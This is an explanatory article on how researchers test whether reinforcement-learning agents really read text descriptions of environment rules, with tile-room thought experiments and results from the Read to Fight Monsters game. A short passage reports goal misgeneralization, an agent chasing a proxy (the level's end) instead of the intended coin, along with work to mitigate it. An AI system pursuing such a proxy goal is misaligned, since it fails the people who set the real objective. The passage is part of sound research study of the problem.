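# Do reinforcement-learning agents use written descriptions of their environment's rules, or memorise correlations with the text?

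## What it means for an agent to use a rule description

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward, which can be zero or negative. An episode is a series of steps from a fresh start to a win, a loss or a time limit. The agent's policy turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the network over many episodes to increase the total reward.

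*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of a reinforcement-learning problem. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T (the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy π(a|s) with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. T and R together are the environment's dynamics, and the agent normally sees neither directly.

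An ordinary agent has to discover the environment's dynamics through experience, and when they change, much of what it learned is wrong. Some researchers therefore also give the agent a text. Luketina and colleagues describe an early example, in which Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) built a program that consulted the manual of the strategy game Civilization II while planning its opening moves. Most later work uses much smaller games, with manuals a few sentences long. An agent that wins such a game with the manual in hand has not necessarily used it, and it takes some care to find out whether it did.

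### Descriptions and instructions

A rule description, or manual, is text about how the environment behaves, while an instruction is text about what the agent should do. In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017) give "Red bat that moves horizontally, left to right" as an example of a description and "Move towards the wooden door" as an example of an instruction. The instruction helps only where there is a door to reach. Narasimhan et al. preferred descriptions because the bat's movement matters whatever the agent's goal is, and because an agent that has learned to interpret the description could apply the same words to a car in a different game.

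A description also leaves the agent much more to work out than an instruction does. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, imagine a cargo robot that hears that the floor is slippery, so objects will slide faster than usual. This isn't a command, so the robot has to combine it with its goal and observations before it can conclude, say, that it should push more gently. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that in extreme cases an instruction-following agent can function without properly connecting the language to its observations. Skill at following instructions is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent can use a description.

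Real texts don't always separate descriptions of the rules from advice on how to act. One sample text in the survey by Luketina and colleagues describes two kinds of skull in a video game, rolling and bouncing, and adds that the player must jump over the rolling skulls and walk under the bouncing ones. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023), a study of agents that use Atari game manuals, notes that manuals in general can mix information about the dynamics with advice on the best policy.

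The research literature also uses "instruction" and "description" loosely, so the content of a sentence is a better guide to which it is than the label a paper gives it. *Select-to-Act* (2026) calls the text in the game Read to Fight Monsters "textual instructions". In the game's original design, presented in *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019), the agent gets a short goal, which is an instruction, and a separate document describing which weapons beat which monsters.

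### Five explanations for one success

Picture a room laid out as a grid, with a ball on the far side that the agent has to reach. Some of the floor tiles have colours, and the tiles of one colour are traps that cost the agent reward. The trap colour changes from one episode to the next, and nothing in the look of a tile gives it away. Along with its view of the room, the agent receives a sentence such as "blue tiles are traps". (The room is a stripped-down version of the benchmark *BabyAI++*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020).)

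The trap's colour changes so that the agent needs the text. If blue were always the trap, the agent could learn from reward alone to avoid blue, and the sentence would be redundant. Zhong and colleagues made the dynamics of their game differ in every episode for this reason. Hanjie and colleagues designed Messenger, a game in which the agent carries a message to a goal while avoiding enemies, so that two games can look identical and differ only in the rewards and the manual. This makes the text useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it as a description of the rules.

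Suppose that after training the agent usually reaches the ball and seldom touches a trap. Perhaps it reads the sentence, links "blue" to the blue tiles and "traps" to what happens when it steps on one, and plans its route accordingly.

The agent might instead use the sentence as a label. A few colours produce only a few sentences, so a network can learn the right behaviour for each whole sentence without treating "blue" and "traps" as separate parts. Cao and colleagues suspected that one of their own agents had memorised sentences in roughly this way.

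Another possibility is a text-blind policy. If Z is the text and o is the observation, the policy π(a|o, Z) is text-blind when its action probabilities are the same for every Z. Such an agent can still do well by walking around every coloured tile, if the room leaves space for that. It can also rely on a chance pattern in the training rooms, for instance that blue was the trap more often than green. Nguyen and Lee give an example of such a false regularity from Messenger, where an agent might learn to assume that a dog is always the goal.

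The agent might also discover the rule by acting, which is in-episode inference. For example, it steps on a blue tile, loses some reward, and avoids blue tiles for the rest of the episode. To do this, it must survive the trap and have some memory of the episode. If the first trap ends the episode, as in BabyAI++, the agent can only learn by elimination. When it steps safely onto a green tile, it can infer that the trap is another colour.

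Finally, an agent that contains a pretrained language model may already know the rule. This can't explain much in the tile room because the colours are arbitrary, although a model trained on human text might well avoid red. Prior knowledge matters more where the rules resemble those of the real world. Luketina and colleagues mention the knowledge that keys open doors as something a pretrained model could contribute. If a manual contains that fact and the agent then uses a key on a door, its success is not evidence that it used the manual.

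An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by changing the sentence. The new sentence pairs familiar words in a way the agent did not see in training. The training rooms contained traps and purple tiles, but never purple traps.

| How the agent succeeds | New sentence | No sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sentence | Avoids the right colour from the first step | Has to guess, or play safe | Avoids the harmless colour and walks into the real trap |
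| Uses it as a label | Has no stored habit to retrieve; probably acts as it would for some similar training sentence | Has to guess, or play safe | Same as reading, if the sentence occurred in training |
| Ignores it | No change | No change | No change |
| Discovers the rule by acting | Early mistakes, then recovery | The same | The same |
| Knew the rule already | Right only where the rule fits prior knowledge | The same | The same |

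A false description on its own can't show whether an agent understands the text or has only memorised it as a label for a habit. If "green tiles are traps" occurred in training, both kinds of agent will avoid green tiles and step on blue ones, even when the blue tiles are the traps. Telling the agents apart requires a description that pairs an object with a property in a way that didn't occur in training. Rewording a familiar description isn't enough, because many of these agents process text with a pretrained language model, which tends to give paraphrases similar internal representations. An agent that has only memorised labels might therefore still retrieve the right habit for "the blue squares are dangerous".

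If an agent's score drops when the rule description is removed, the cause can be hard to identify. A network that has always received text may do worse on a blank input mainly because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the information. Training a second agent without the text from the start avoids that problem, but it measures how much the text can add rather than how much the original agent relies on it.

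An agent that understands a false sentence and has a memory should stop trusting the sentence after the first trap it didn't expect. An agent that ignores false text late in an episode may therefore be both reading the text and learning from experience. The first few steps are the most informative, because the agent has not yet learned anything by acting. Agents probably often combine reading with other strategies. For example, an agent could read the colour words well, handle "slippery" by trial and error, and treat some frequent sentence as a label.

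### Linking names and linking behaviour

Using a rule description takes at least two skills. Hanjie and colleagues define an entity as an object that appears as a symbol in the observation, and a role as the part that the entity plays in the current game (enemy, message or goal). One skill, entity grounding, is learning which symbol a word refers to. The agent isn't told which symbol stands for a mage, so it has to work out from rewards alone that "mage", or "wizard", goes with one particular symbol. Once it has done so, it can find the mage from a single frame.

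Now put two mages in the same game, and let the manual state that the chasing mage is an enemy and the fleeing mage is the goal. The word "mage" fits both, so the agent has to watch their positions over several frames and match the movement to the right sentence. This is dynamics grounding. Nguyen and Lee give their agent a number that shows what is involved. Take the direction from the agent to the entity and the direction in which the entity has just moved, each as a vector of length one, and compute their dot product:

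D = (p_entity − p_agent)/‖p_entity − p_agent‖ · (p_entity − p_previous)/‖p_entity − p_previous‖

Here p is a position on the grid, and p_previous is the entity's position one step earlier. A value near 1 means the entity is moving directly away from the agent, and a value near −1 means it is moving directly towards the agent. Computing this value requires more than one frame.

An agent can have one of these skills without the other. Hanjie and colleagues report that their model was effective at matching names to symbols but weak at telling descriptions apart by movement. The sentence about the tiles requires both skills. The agent can match "blue" to the current picture of the room, but it can connect "traps" only to what happens when it steps on the tile.

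Experiments also differ in how much the designers match descriptions to entities in advance. Narasimhan and colleagues attach each description to its entity before the agent sees it. In Read to Fight Monsters, the grid cells contain words, so "goblin" in the document matches "goblin" on the map. Messenger has neither aid, so success there is stronger evidence of entity grounding than success in the other two games.

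### What grounding means in these experiments

Luketina and colleagues describe grounding as learning the correspondence between language and features of the environment. This is slightly too broad for the present question, since an agent that uses whole sentences as labels has also learned a kind of correspondence. A stricter working definition is that an agent grounds a text when it links the words to what it observes and does, so that its behaviour follows the text's content even when known words appear in new combinations. The new combinations are the most important part of the definition because they help distinguish grounding from using whole sentences as labels. The definition concerns behaviour, allows for degrees of grounding, and leaves open whether the agent understands anything as a person does.

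Philosophers use "grounding" for a harder problem. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, when all their apparent meaning might come from the people who interpret them. He compared the machine's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unexplained signs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this concern to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them, and argue that a system trained only on the expressions cannot learn it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, disagree. They argue that some models trained on text alone can have states that refer to things in the world, and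 that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The dispute is still open, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls the negative view the most commonly accepted one while also presenting newer arguments against it. Experiments with tiles and mages won't settle the dispute, because an agent that earns reward by acting learns from more than text, and Bender and Koller explicitly allow that extra data of this kind might teach some meaning. An agent's success in avoiding purple tiles also doesn't show whether "purple" means anything to the network.

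Harnad borrows from Wittgenstein a distinction that does apply here, between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A thermostat switches on the furnace when the room gets cold, but the rule is not written anywhere inside it. Similarly, a text-blind agent that avoids every coloured tile only behaves in accordance with "blue tiles are traps". Harnad's criterion for following a rule concerns the system's internal structure. Experimenters mostly settle for checking whether the behaviour changes in the right way when the sentence does, which is easier.

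### Screens without images

Papers in this area often describe their agents as learning from images or visual input, but the agents usually receive a grid of numbers, symbols or text. The "image-only" agent of Cao and colleagues receives a 7×7 grid around its position, with three numbers per cell. Messenger supplies a 10×10 grid of entity symbols. Read to Fight Monsters gives its agent the contents of each cell as text, and the colourful monsters in its illustrations are there for human readers.

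Nguyen and Lee say they simplify perception in order to study language. This is reasonable because it makes failures easier to trace. If an agent on a symbolic grid steps on the wrong tile, the problem is more likely to be in the text or the planning, since the agent can't have misperceived the tile. But success shows only that the agent can link words to ready-made symbols. A symbolic grid can't test whether the same agent could connect "slippery" to a wet patch in a camera image.

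## When a description can change what the best agent does

Whether an agent uses a text depends partly on whether the text could have helped it. The sentence about traps is equally true across versions of the tile room, but it is worth half of the available reward in some versions and almost nothing in others.

### A family of environments with a hidden rule

The usual formal setting is the contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a set of contexts and a function that assigns an ordinary Markov decision process to each context c. These processes share states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities and rewards. One of their examples is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age or device, which the site may not know. In the tile room, c is the trap colour, which stays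 the same until the episode ends.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this setting to cover agents that meet new contexts after training. They specify how often each context occurs, whether the agent observes it, and which contexts appear in training and which in testing. They also let the policy depend on the whole history of the episode. Of the 55 environments they catalogue, 42 vary the starting state but only 19, including Read to Fight Monsters, vary the dynamics.

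Let L be the description, A the agent's next action, and O everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, including rewards. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same notation for Read to Fight Monsters and Messenger, where the text is fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. An agent with the text follows a policy π(a|o, l), and a text-blind agent follows π(a|o).

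Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, work out when a policy needs information about the context. For any two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both, or the best action differs in at least one state, called a "conflict state". Their smallest example has three states. In one context, an action leads to a state with a reward of 10. In another, the same action leads to a different state, with a reward of 1. In a third, it leads to the same state as in the first context, but the reward there is now 1. An agent that can't tell the contexts apart will sometimes choose badly, however long it trains. In the tile room, the conflict state is the square in front of the coloured tiles.

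The conflict disappears if the agent can tell the context from its observations. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a good benchmark should have one policy that is optimal in all of its training and test tasks. Hidden changes in gravity break this principle for a simulated robot, because the positions and velocities of its joints at one moment don't reveal how strong gravity is. The designer can fix the benchmark by adding the gravity setting to the observation, or by giving the agent its recent history so that it can work the setting out. A written description of the rules is like adding the setting to the observation, but in words. Recent history is of little use where the first trap ends the episode.

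### What the text is worth, and whether the agent relies on it

Write G for the total reward in an episode. The value of the text is

V = max over π(a|o, l) of E[G] − max over π(a|o) of E[G]

The value of the text is the best average return any agent could achieve with the observations and the text, minus the best any agent could achieve with the observations alone. It can't be negative, because an agent can ignore the text. This value depends only on the environment and the mix of episodes, so researchers can calculate it before training an agent.

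Decision theorists have used this idea since Howard's work on the value of information in 1966. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation "material" if removing it lowers the best achievable result. In the paper's example, a model predicts the grades that applicants will get at a university. Knowing an applicant's high school improves the predictions, but knowing their gender doesn't, because in this example gender has no bearing on grades.

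A description can be informative without helping an agent act much better. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the information an agent needs to identify a hidden context from the information it needs to act as well as if it knew the context. For example, Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to control a standard simulated pendulum and then changed one property at a time. The agent performed about equally well after every change to the maximum starting angle, but badly after several changes to gravity or to the pendulum's length. An accurate sentence about the starting angle would therefore have helped this agent very little, while one about gravity might have helped a lot.

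Reliance on the text is a property of a particular agent. One way to measure it is the conditional mutual information between the action and the text, given the observations:

I(A; L | O) = Σ p(o, l, a) log₂ [ p(a|o, l) / p(a|o) ]

Suppose an onlooker has seen everything the agent has seen and is trying to predict its next action. I(A; L | O) is the average amount by which reading the text reduces the onlooker's uncertainty. If the onlooker thinks two actions are equally likely and the text shows which one the agent will take, the reduction is one bit. For a text-blind policy, the reduction is zero.

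A measure of whether an agent uses a description should take the agent's observations into account. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied agents that send each other messages while playing simple games. They showed that a measure that ignores the current game's payoffs can miss an agent that uses every message it receives, because the right response to a message depends on the payoffs. The same can happen in the tile room if the red and blue tiles swap sides at random. An agent that correctly uses the sentence "red tiles are traps" will then go left half the time and right half the time. The onlooker can predict its direction no better than chance from the sentence alone, but can predict it every time with a picture of the room as well.

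Leaving out the agent's history leads to the opposite mistake. An agent that found the trap by stepping on it seems to be following the manual if the experimenter looks only at the current picture. It is safer to change only the text and see whether the action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues did this with their agents' messages. The messages predicted what the sender was about to do, but changing a message usually had almost no effect on the receiver.

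The value of a text does not determine whether an agent relies on it. An agent can ignore a text that would help it, or rely on one that has no value, for example by choosing between two equally good paths according to whether the manual mentions red.

### The tile room in numbers

Reduce the room to a single choice. A red tile and a blue tile lie between the agent and the ball, and one of them is a trap. Crossing safely pays 1. Stepping on the trap ends the episode with 0. If the two colours are equally likely to be the trap, an agent that reads the sentence averages 1 and a text-blind agent averages 0.5. Fairly small changes to the room make the text worth much less:

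| Version of the room | Reader's return | Best text-blind return | Value of the text | Reader's reliance at the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, no way around | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Equal odds, safe detour worth 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| Red is the trap in 95% of episodes, no way around | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits |
| Equal odds, trap costs 0.02 and the agent can try again | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 bit |

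In the second room, the best text-blind agent always takes the detour. In the third, it always crosses the blue tile. If the trap ends the episode, the likelier trap colour has probability p, and the detour gives a reward of d, then reading the text raises the best agent's average reward by 1 − max(p, d). In the last room, the text-blind agent tries a tile at random. Half the time it is right and gets 1, and half the time it loses 0.02 and then uses the other tile, so it averages 0.99. It needs memory to do this, but the manual would add only 0.01 to its average.

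When the text adds little to the score an agent can reach, a high score is therefore poor evidence that the agent reads it. In the room with the detour, an agent can score up to 0.9 without the sentence, so only a higher score is evidence that the sentence helped. Similarly, in robotics, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that removing the instruction slightly raised the success rate when each scene already identified the task.

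Outside such simple rooms, researchers usually don't know the best possible returns and have to estimate them. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole whose length varied. They compared specialists, each trained on one length, with a single agent trained on all the lengths without being told which one it had. The single agent scored at least 30 points lower and completed about 40% fewer episodes. This gap is a rough estimate of how much knowing the pole's length could help, though the specialists may not have reached the best possible return either.

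An agent may also fail to benefit from information it has. Benjamins and colleagues added the pendulum's length to the agent's observations as a number, so the agent didn't have to read any text. Its average performance didn't change meaningfully, although some training runs failed altogether, which made the comparison noisy.

### Why training scores leave the explanation open

In the earlier example of the room, red is the trap in 95% of training episodes. A text-blind agent that always crosses the blue tile scores 0.95, which most people would probably take as a sign that it had learned the task. If blue is instead the trap in 95% of test episodes, the same agent scores 0.05, far below the 0.5 it would get by guessing, while an agent that reads the sentence still scores 1.

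*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Varying the coin's position more during training made this less common.

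*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as a theorem. In the paper, a training level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce reward. Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training ends within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem is about goals, but the same arithmetic applies to whether an agent uses the description. In the tile room, the distinguishing episodes are the 5% in which blue is the trap, so training that gets within 0.05 of the optimum may produce an agent that always crosses the blue tile. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which policies the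 network learns most easily.

If the scene and the text are perfectly correlated, even flawless performance in training doesn't show whether an agent uses the text. Suppose the walls are grey whenever red is the trap and white whenever blue is. An agent that looks at the walls and an agent that reads the sentence will take the same actions and earn the same reward in every training episode.

Measuring an agent's reliance on the text in the training episodes doesn't help either. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound I(A; L | O) ≤ H(L | O), where I(A; L | O) is the measured reliance and H(L | O) is the uncertainty about the text that remains after seeing the observations. When the walls reveal the sentence, both are zero, even for an agent that reads every word. Lian and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary imitation learning can't teach a robot to depend on its instructions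 beyond what the scene already conveys. The bound shows slightly less than that, because it only describes behaviour in the training episodes, where an agent might have learned to read the sentence instead of looking at the walls. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to break the correlation, for instance by pairing grey walls with "blue tiles are traps" and making blue the trap.

The designer can also change the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is greatest. In the room with no way around, a text-blind agent that crosses the red tile with probability q loses q on average when red is the trap and 1 − q when blue is, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. In their grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than standard training, though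 they still sometimes failed.

### Why only new descriptions reveal label use

Regret-based training would not expose an agent that uses each sentence as a label, because such an agent has no regret in any room whose sentence it has memorised. Hallak and colleagues mention this strategy in passing, noting that if the learner can see the context and there are only K contexts, it can "simply learn K different models". The tile room has two sentences, so the agent needs only two stored habits.

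In the room with equal odds and no way around, both this agent and a genuine reader score 1, and both have a reliance of one bit. Mutual information depends only on which texts go with which actions, so an experimenter could replace each sentence with a different serial number, retrain a label-using agent, and get the same figure. Benjamins and colleagues make the related point that a random seed, which many games use to generate their levels, identifies a level exactly but carries no meaning that would help with the next one.

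Telling the two agents apart takes familiar words in new pairs, like the purple traps mentioned earlier. Suppose there are three colours and three types of tile: traps, slippery tiles that carry the agent one square too far, and sticky tiles that hold it for a turn. Each room has two colours of tile, each of a different type, and its manual has one sentence for each colour. The experimenter keeps three combinations out of training:

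| | Trap | Slippery | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test only |
| Blue | Training | Test only | Training |
| Purple | Test only | Training | Training |

These rules allow eighteen manuals, nine of which contain no test-only combination. An agent that uses manuals as labels can memorise all nine, but it has no stored response to "red tiles are slippery, purple tiles are traps". The closest manual it has memorised may be "red tiles are slippery, purple tiles are sticky", and the behaviour it learned for that manual could take it straight across the purple tiles. An agent that reads the manuals has learned "purple" from slippery and sticky purple tiles and "traps" from red and blue ones, so it can combine the two meanings.

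Kirk and colleagues call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation, because each factor takes a value seen in training but the combination is new. They warn that the test becomes harder when training covers too few combinations. If every red tile in training were a trap, every blue tile slippery and every purple tile sticky, the agent could not learn that colour and type can vary separately. The text would also add no information during training, because each tile's colour would already identify its type.

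Keeping combinations out of training also gives the agent a reason to rely on colour. Purple tiles were never traps in training, so the agent has reason to treat them as safe without consulting the manual. An agent that reads fairly well but also gives some weight to colour might still step on a purple trap, which makes failure on the new combinations harder to interpret than success. A second agent, trained in the same rooms without text, can show how strongly the colours alone push an agent towards the mistake.

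An agent can also succeed under new descriptions without reading them. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts. The agent that always crosses the blue tile has a gap of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which reveals that it isn't following the manual. But an agent that always takes a safe detour that returns 0.9 does equally well under every manual, so its gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent acting at random can have a gap of zero too. New descriptions can therefore only separate agents that read the text from other agents in rooms where ignoring the text lowers the return.

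## Tests on held-out rules: Read to Fight Monsters

An agent that ignores the text in Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM) would lose about three games in four on average, so a high win rate is much stronger evidence that an agent uses the text than it would be in a room with a safe detour. Zhong and colleagues tested their trained agents on rules absent from training.

### From the goal to the goblin

The agent moves around a small grid with two monsters and two weapons. Each monster has an element, such as fire or poison, and each weapon has a modifier, such as "fanatical" or "arcane". The document lists which monsters belong to which team and which modifiers beat which element. A separate goal names the team to defeat. These assignments change from game to game, so fanatical weapons might beat fire monsters in one game and cold monsters in the next.

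In the paper's example, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The monsters are a fire goblin and a poison bat, and one of the weapons is a fanatical sword. To win, the agent has to:

1. take the name of the target team from the goal (the Order of the Forest);
2. find that team's monsters in the document (goblin, jaguar and lynx);
3. see which of them is on the grid, and what its element is (a goblin, fire);
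4. find the modifiers that beat fire in the document (fanatical and shimmering);
5. see which weapon on the grid has one of those modifiers (the sword);
6. pick up the fanatical sword;
7. fight the fire goblin.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for any other outcome. It loses if it fights the bat, or if it fights the goblin with the wrong weapon. It can carry only one weapon at a time.

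The other weapon on the grid beats the bat. An agent that works out which weapon beats which monster but ignores the goal therefore wins only half its games, as does one that identifies the right monster but picks a weapon at random. An agent that guesses both wins a quarter. Agents can't discover the rules by trying them out, because the first fight decides the game. Leaving aside a small penalty for each step during training, the average reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect play. Using the text can therefore raise the average reward by up to 1.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

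### Which rules are new

Training and evaluation share no assignment of monster, team, modifier and element. There are more than 2 million possible environments before counting differences in wording, and more than 15 billion possible documents. These numbers alone wouldn't prevent memorisation. The first stage of training lasted 100 million frames, or about 10 million games if each takes ten steps, so an agent could have played many of the training games several times. But memorising those games wouldn't help it in evaluation, because none of the evaluation games appear in training.

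Each evaluation game presents a new combination of facts. Zhong and colleagues don't describe holding out individual pairs such as "fanatical" and "fire", and eight modifiers and four elements make only 32 pairs, so an agent has very probably seen "fanatical beats fire" many times in training, alongside different facts about the other monsters and weapons. This makes the test easier than the one with purple traps, where the pair itself was new. An agent could pass by treating each short sentence as a label and combining the labels correctly, which is a limited kind of reading but far more than recalling one learned behaviour for a whole document.

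The random assignments also make a failure on new rules easier to interpret than the purple traps do. No modifier is tied to a particular element in training, so the agent has no reason to form a habit about fanatical weapons.

### How txt2π connects the document to the grid

The goal in the example doesn't mention fire, so the agent has to find the goblin on the grid before it can tell that the sentence about fire matters. It then has to find that sentence before it can tell that the sword matters. Zhong and colleagues designed their model, txt2π, to pass information in both directions between the text and the grid.

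The model begins by turning the document into a list of vectors, h₁ to hₙ, one for each word. It does this with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text forwards and backwards so that each vector also reflects the surrounding words. It condenses the goal into a single vector, c_goal, and compares this with every word of the document:

a = softmax(c_goal · h₁, …, c_goal · hₙ), c_doc = Σ aᵢhᵢ

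The softmax turns the n comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, so the summary c_doc consists mostly of the words that best match the goal. This operation, called attention, should pick out the sentence about the Order of the Forest after successful training.

Five further layers then combine the text with the grid. Let x be the text vector, which includes c_doc and summaries of the goal and the agent's inventory, and let X be the grid features, one vector per cell. The text produces a scale γ and a shift β, which modify the features of every cell:

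V_grid = ReLU((1 + γ(x)) · Conv(X) + β(x))

Conv mixes each cell's features with those of its neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer of this kind could, for example, amplify the features of any cell that contains a goblin. The grid features also produce a scale Γ and a shift B for the text, with different values in each cell:

V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ(X)) · (Wx + b) + B(X))

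The layer adds V_grid and V_text, then forms a summary, s, by taking the largest value of each feature across the grid. The next layer uses s to attend to the document again. If s represents a fire goblin, this layer can give more weight to the sentence about fire. After the last layer, a small network converts s into a probability for each action.

An earlier method, FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), has only the first of these equations, so the text modifies the grid features but not the reverse. Zhong and colleagues' two baselines were a FiLM model and a convolutional network that attaches a summary of the text to every cell.

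### Results on the simplest version

In the simplest version, the monsters stand still, each team has one monster, each element has one modifier, and the wording is fixed. Zhong and colleagues trained each model five times on a 6×6 grid. They also trained three versions of txt2π that each lacked one part: attention from the goal to the document, attention from the grid to the document, or the grid's effect on the text features. The table gives the average percentage of games won and the standard deviation across runs.

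| Model | Training rules | New rules | New rules, 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 24 ± 0 | 25 ± 1 | 13 ± 1 |
| FiLM | 49 ± 1 | 49 ± 2 | 32 ± 3 |
| Cut-down versions of txt2π | 49 | 49 | 35 to 40 |
| txt2π | 84 ± 21 | 83 ± 21 | 66 ± 22 |

On the 6×6 grid, txt2π did almost exactly as well on new rules as on the rules it had trained on. An agent that had only memorised the training rules would have had to guess. Choosing both the monster and the weapon at random should score 25%, which is what the convolutional baseline scored. The baseline also received the document, but apparently did not benefit from it.

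Zhong and colleagues report that the cut-down agents scoring near 49% often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster. They had learned to connect the goal to a team and the team to a monster, but not to look up the monster's weakness. These agents correctly used part of the text, even under rules they had not seen before. The win rate alone couldn't have shown which part, because an agent that matched weapons to monsters but ignored the goal would also have won about half its games.

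All the models did worse on the larger grid, and some of the losses probably come from movement, such as failing to reach a monster before time runs out. The convolutional baseline fell from 25% to 13%, even though guessing is no harder on a larger grid. txt2π's lower score there therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it used the text less well.

The win rate for txt2π varies widely between runs (±21). Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022), who trained other agents on the same game, explain in *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation* that an agent's win rate jumps when it masters another cross-reference, so runs that stop at different points end up far apart. Four runs that won about 93% of their games and one that won about 47% would give almost exactly 84 ± 21. If the runs were roughly like this, most agents had nearly mastered the game, one had learned only part of the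 reasoning, and none had a win rate near 84%.

### The full game

In the full game, the monsters move, stepping towards the agent 60% of the time and at random otherwise. Each team has several monsters, each element has several modifiers, and the wording varies. The sentences come from human-written templates, 12 for the goal and 10 for each of the two types of rule.

Agents that started on the full game did no better than guessing. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, in which the agents learned the simplest version first and then met one new difficulty at a time, with 50 million frames for each. These are the win rates on the training rules, on 6×6 grids:

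| Version of the game | Trained from scratch | Trained through the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84 ± 20 | – |
| With moving monsters | 26 ± 7 | 85 ± 9 |
| With larger teams as well | 23 ± 2 | 77 ± 10 |
| With varied wording as well (full game) | 23 ± 2 | 65 ± 17 |

More training from scratch doesn't seem to help. In *Reader*, Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) trained txt2π for 100 million frames without a curriculum, as a baseline for their planning agent. With two moving monsters, txt2π won 24% of its games, whichever style of wording they used. Using the text would have helped a great deal in these games, and the model was capable of it, but the agents behaved as if the text weren't there. A win or loss at the end of a game gives an agent little information about which of several steps went wrong, and an agent that can't yet do most of the steps is rarely rewarded for getting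 one right.

The curriculum agents won 65% of games under the training rules and 55% under new ones. A second set of agents, which completed the last stage on 10×10 grids, fell from 61% to 43%. Both win rates under new rules are well above guessing, so the agents got something from the document that carried over. But the simplest version of the game showed no such gap, and some of what these agents learned in the full game evidently worked only for the training rules. The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only five runs and their win rates under new rules had standard deviations of 22 and 13 points. Oddly, the agents that had trained only on small grids won 55% of games on large ones, more than the agents that had trained on large ones.

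Zhong and colleagues saw two kinds of failure when they watched the weaker agents play. Some agents occasionally took the wrong item, as one would expect from partial reading. Others got stuck evading monsters until time ran out, which could happen to an agent that understood the document perfectly. A win rate of 43% therefore understates how often the agents knew what to do, though it is hard to say by how much. The paper says human players can consistently solve the full game but gives no figure.

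### Rock-paper-scissors with new links and new letters

Zhong and colleagues also made a smaller game that separates degrees of novelty. Its document describes a cycle among three letters, such as a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The grid contains one monster labelled with one of these letters, such as a "b goblin", and an item for each letter. The goal is always to defeat the monster. To do this, the agent has to look up which letter beats the monster's, fetch the item with that letter, and fight.

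There are three ways of choosing the held-out documents:

| Held-out documents | Letters seen in training? | Links such as "a beats b" seen in training? |
|---|---|---|
| New cycles | Yes | Yes |
| New links | Yes | No |
| New letters and links | No | No |

All the models did well on new cycles without further training, and txt2π did best. Again, the models can't have relied on memorised documents, but they may have relied on memorised sentences.

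New links are closer to the purple traps, because familiar letters appear in pairs that the agent hasn't seen, but the evidence here is weaker. Zhong and colleagues let the agents continue training on the held-out documents and compared them with agents that started from nothing. The experienced agents learned much faster, even when the letters were new. They could have gained this advantage by learning to read sentences of the form "x beats y", but they had also learned to walk to an item, pick it up and take it to the monster, and those skills alone would have given them a head start. Win rates on the new links before any further training would have been more informative.

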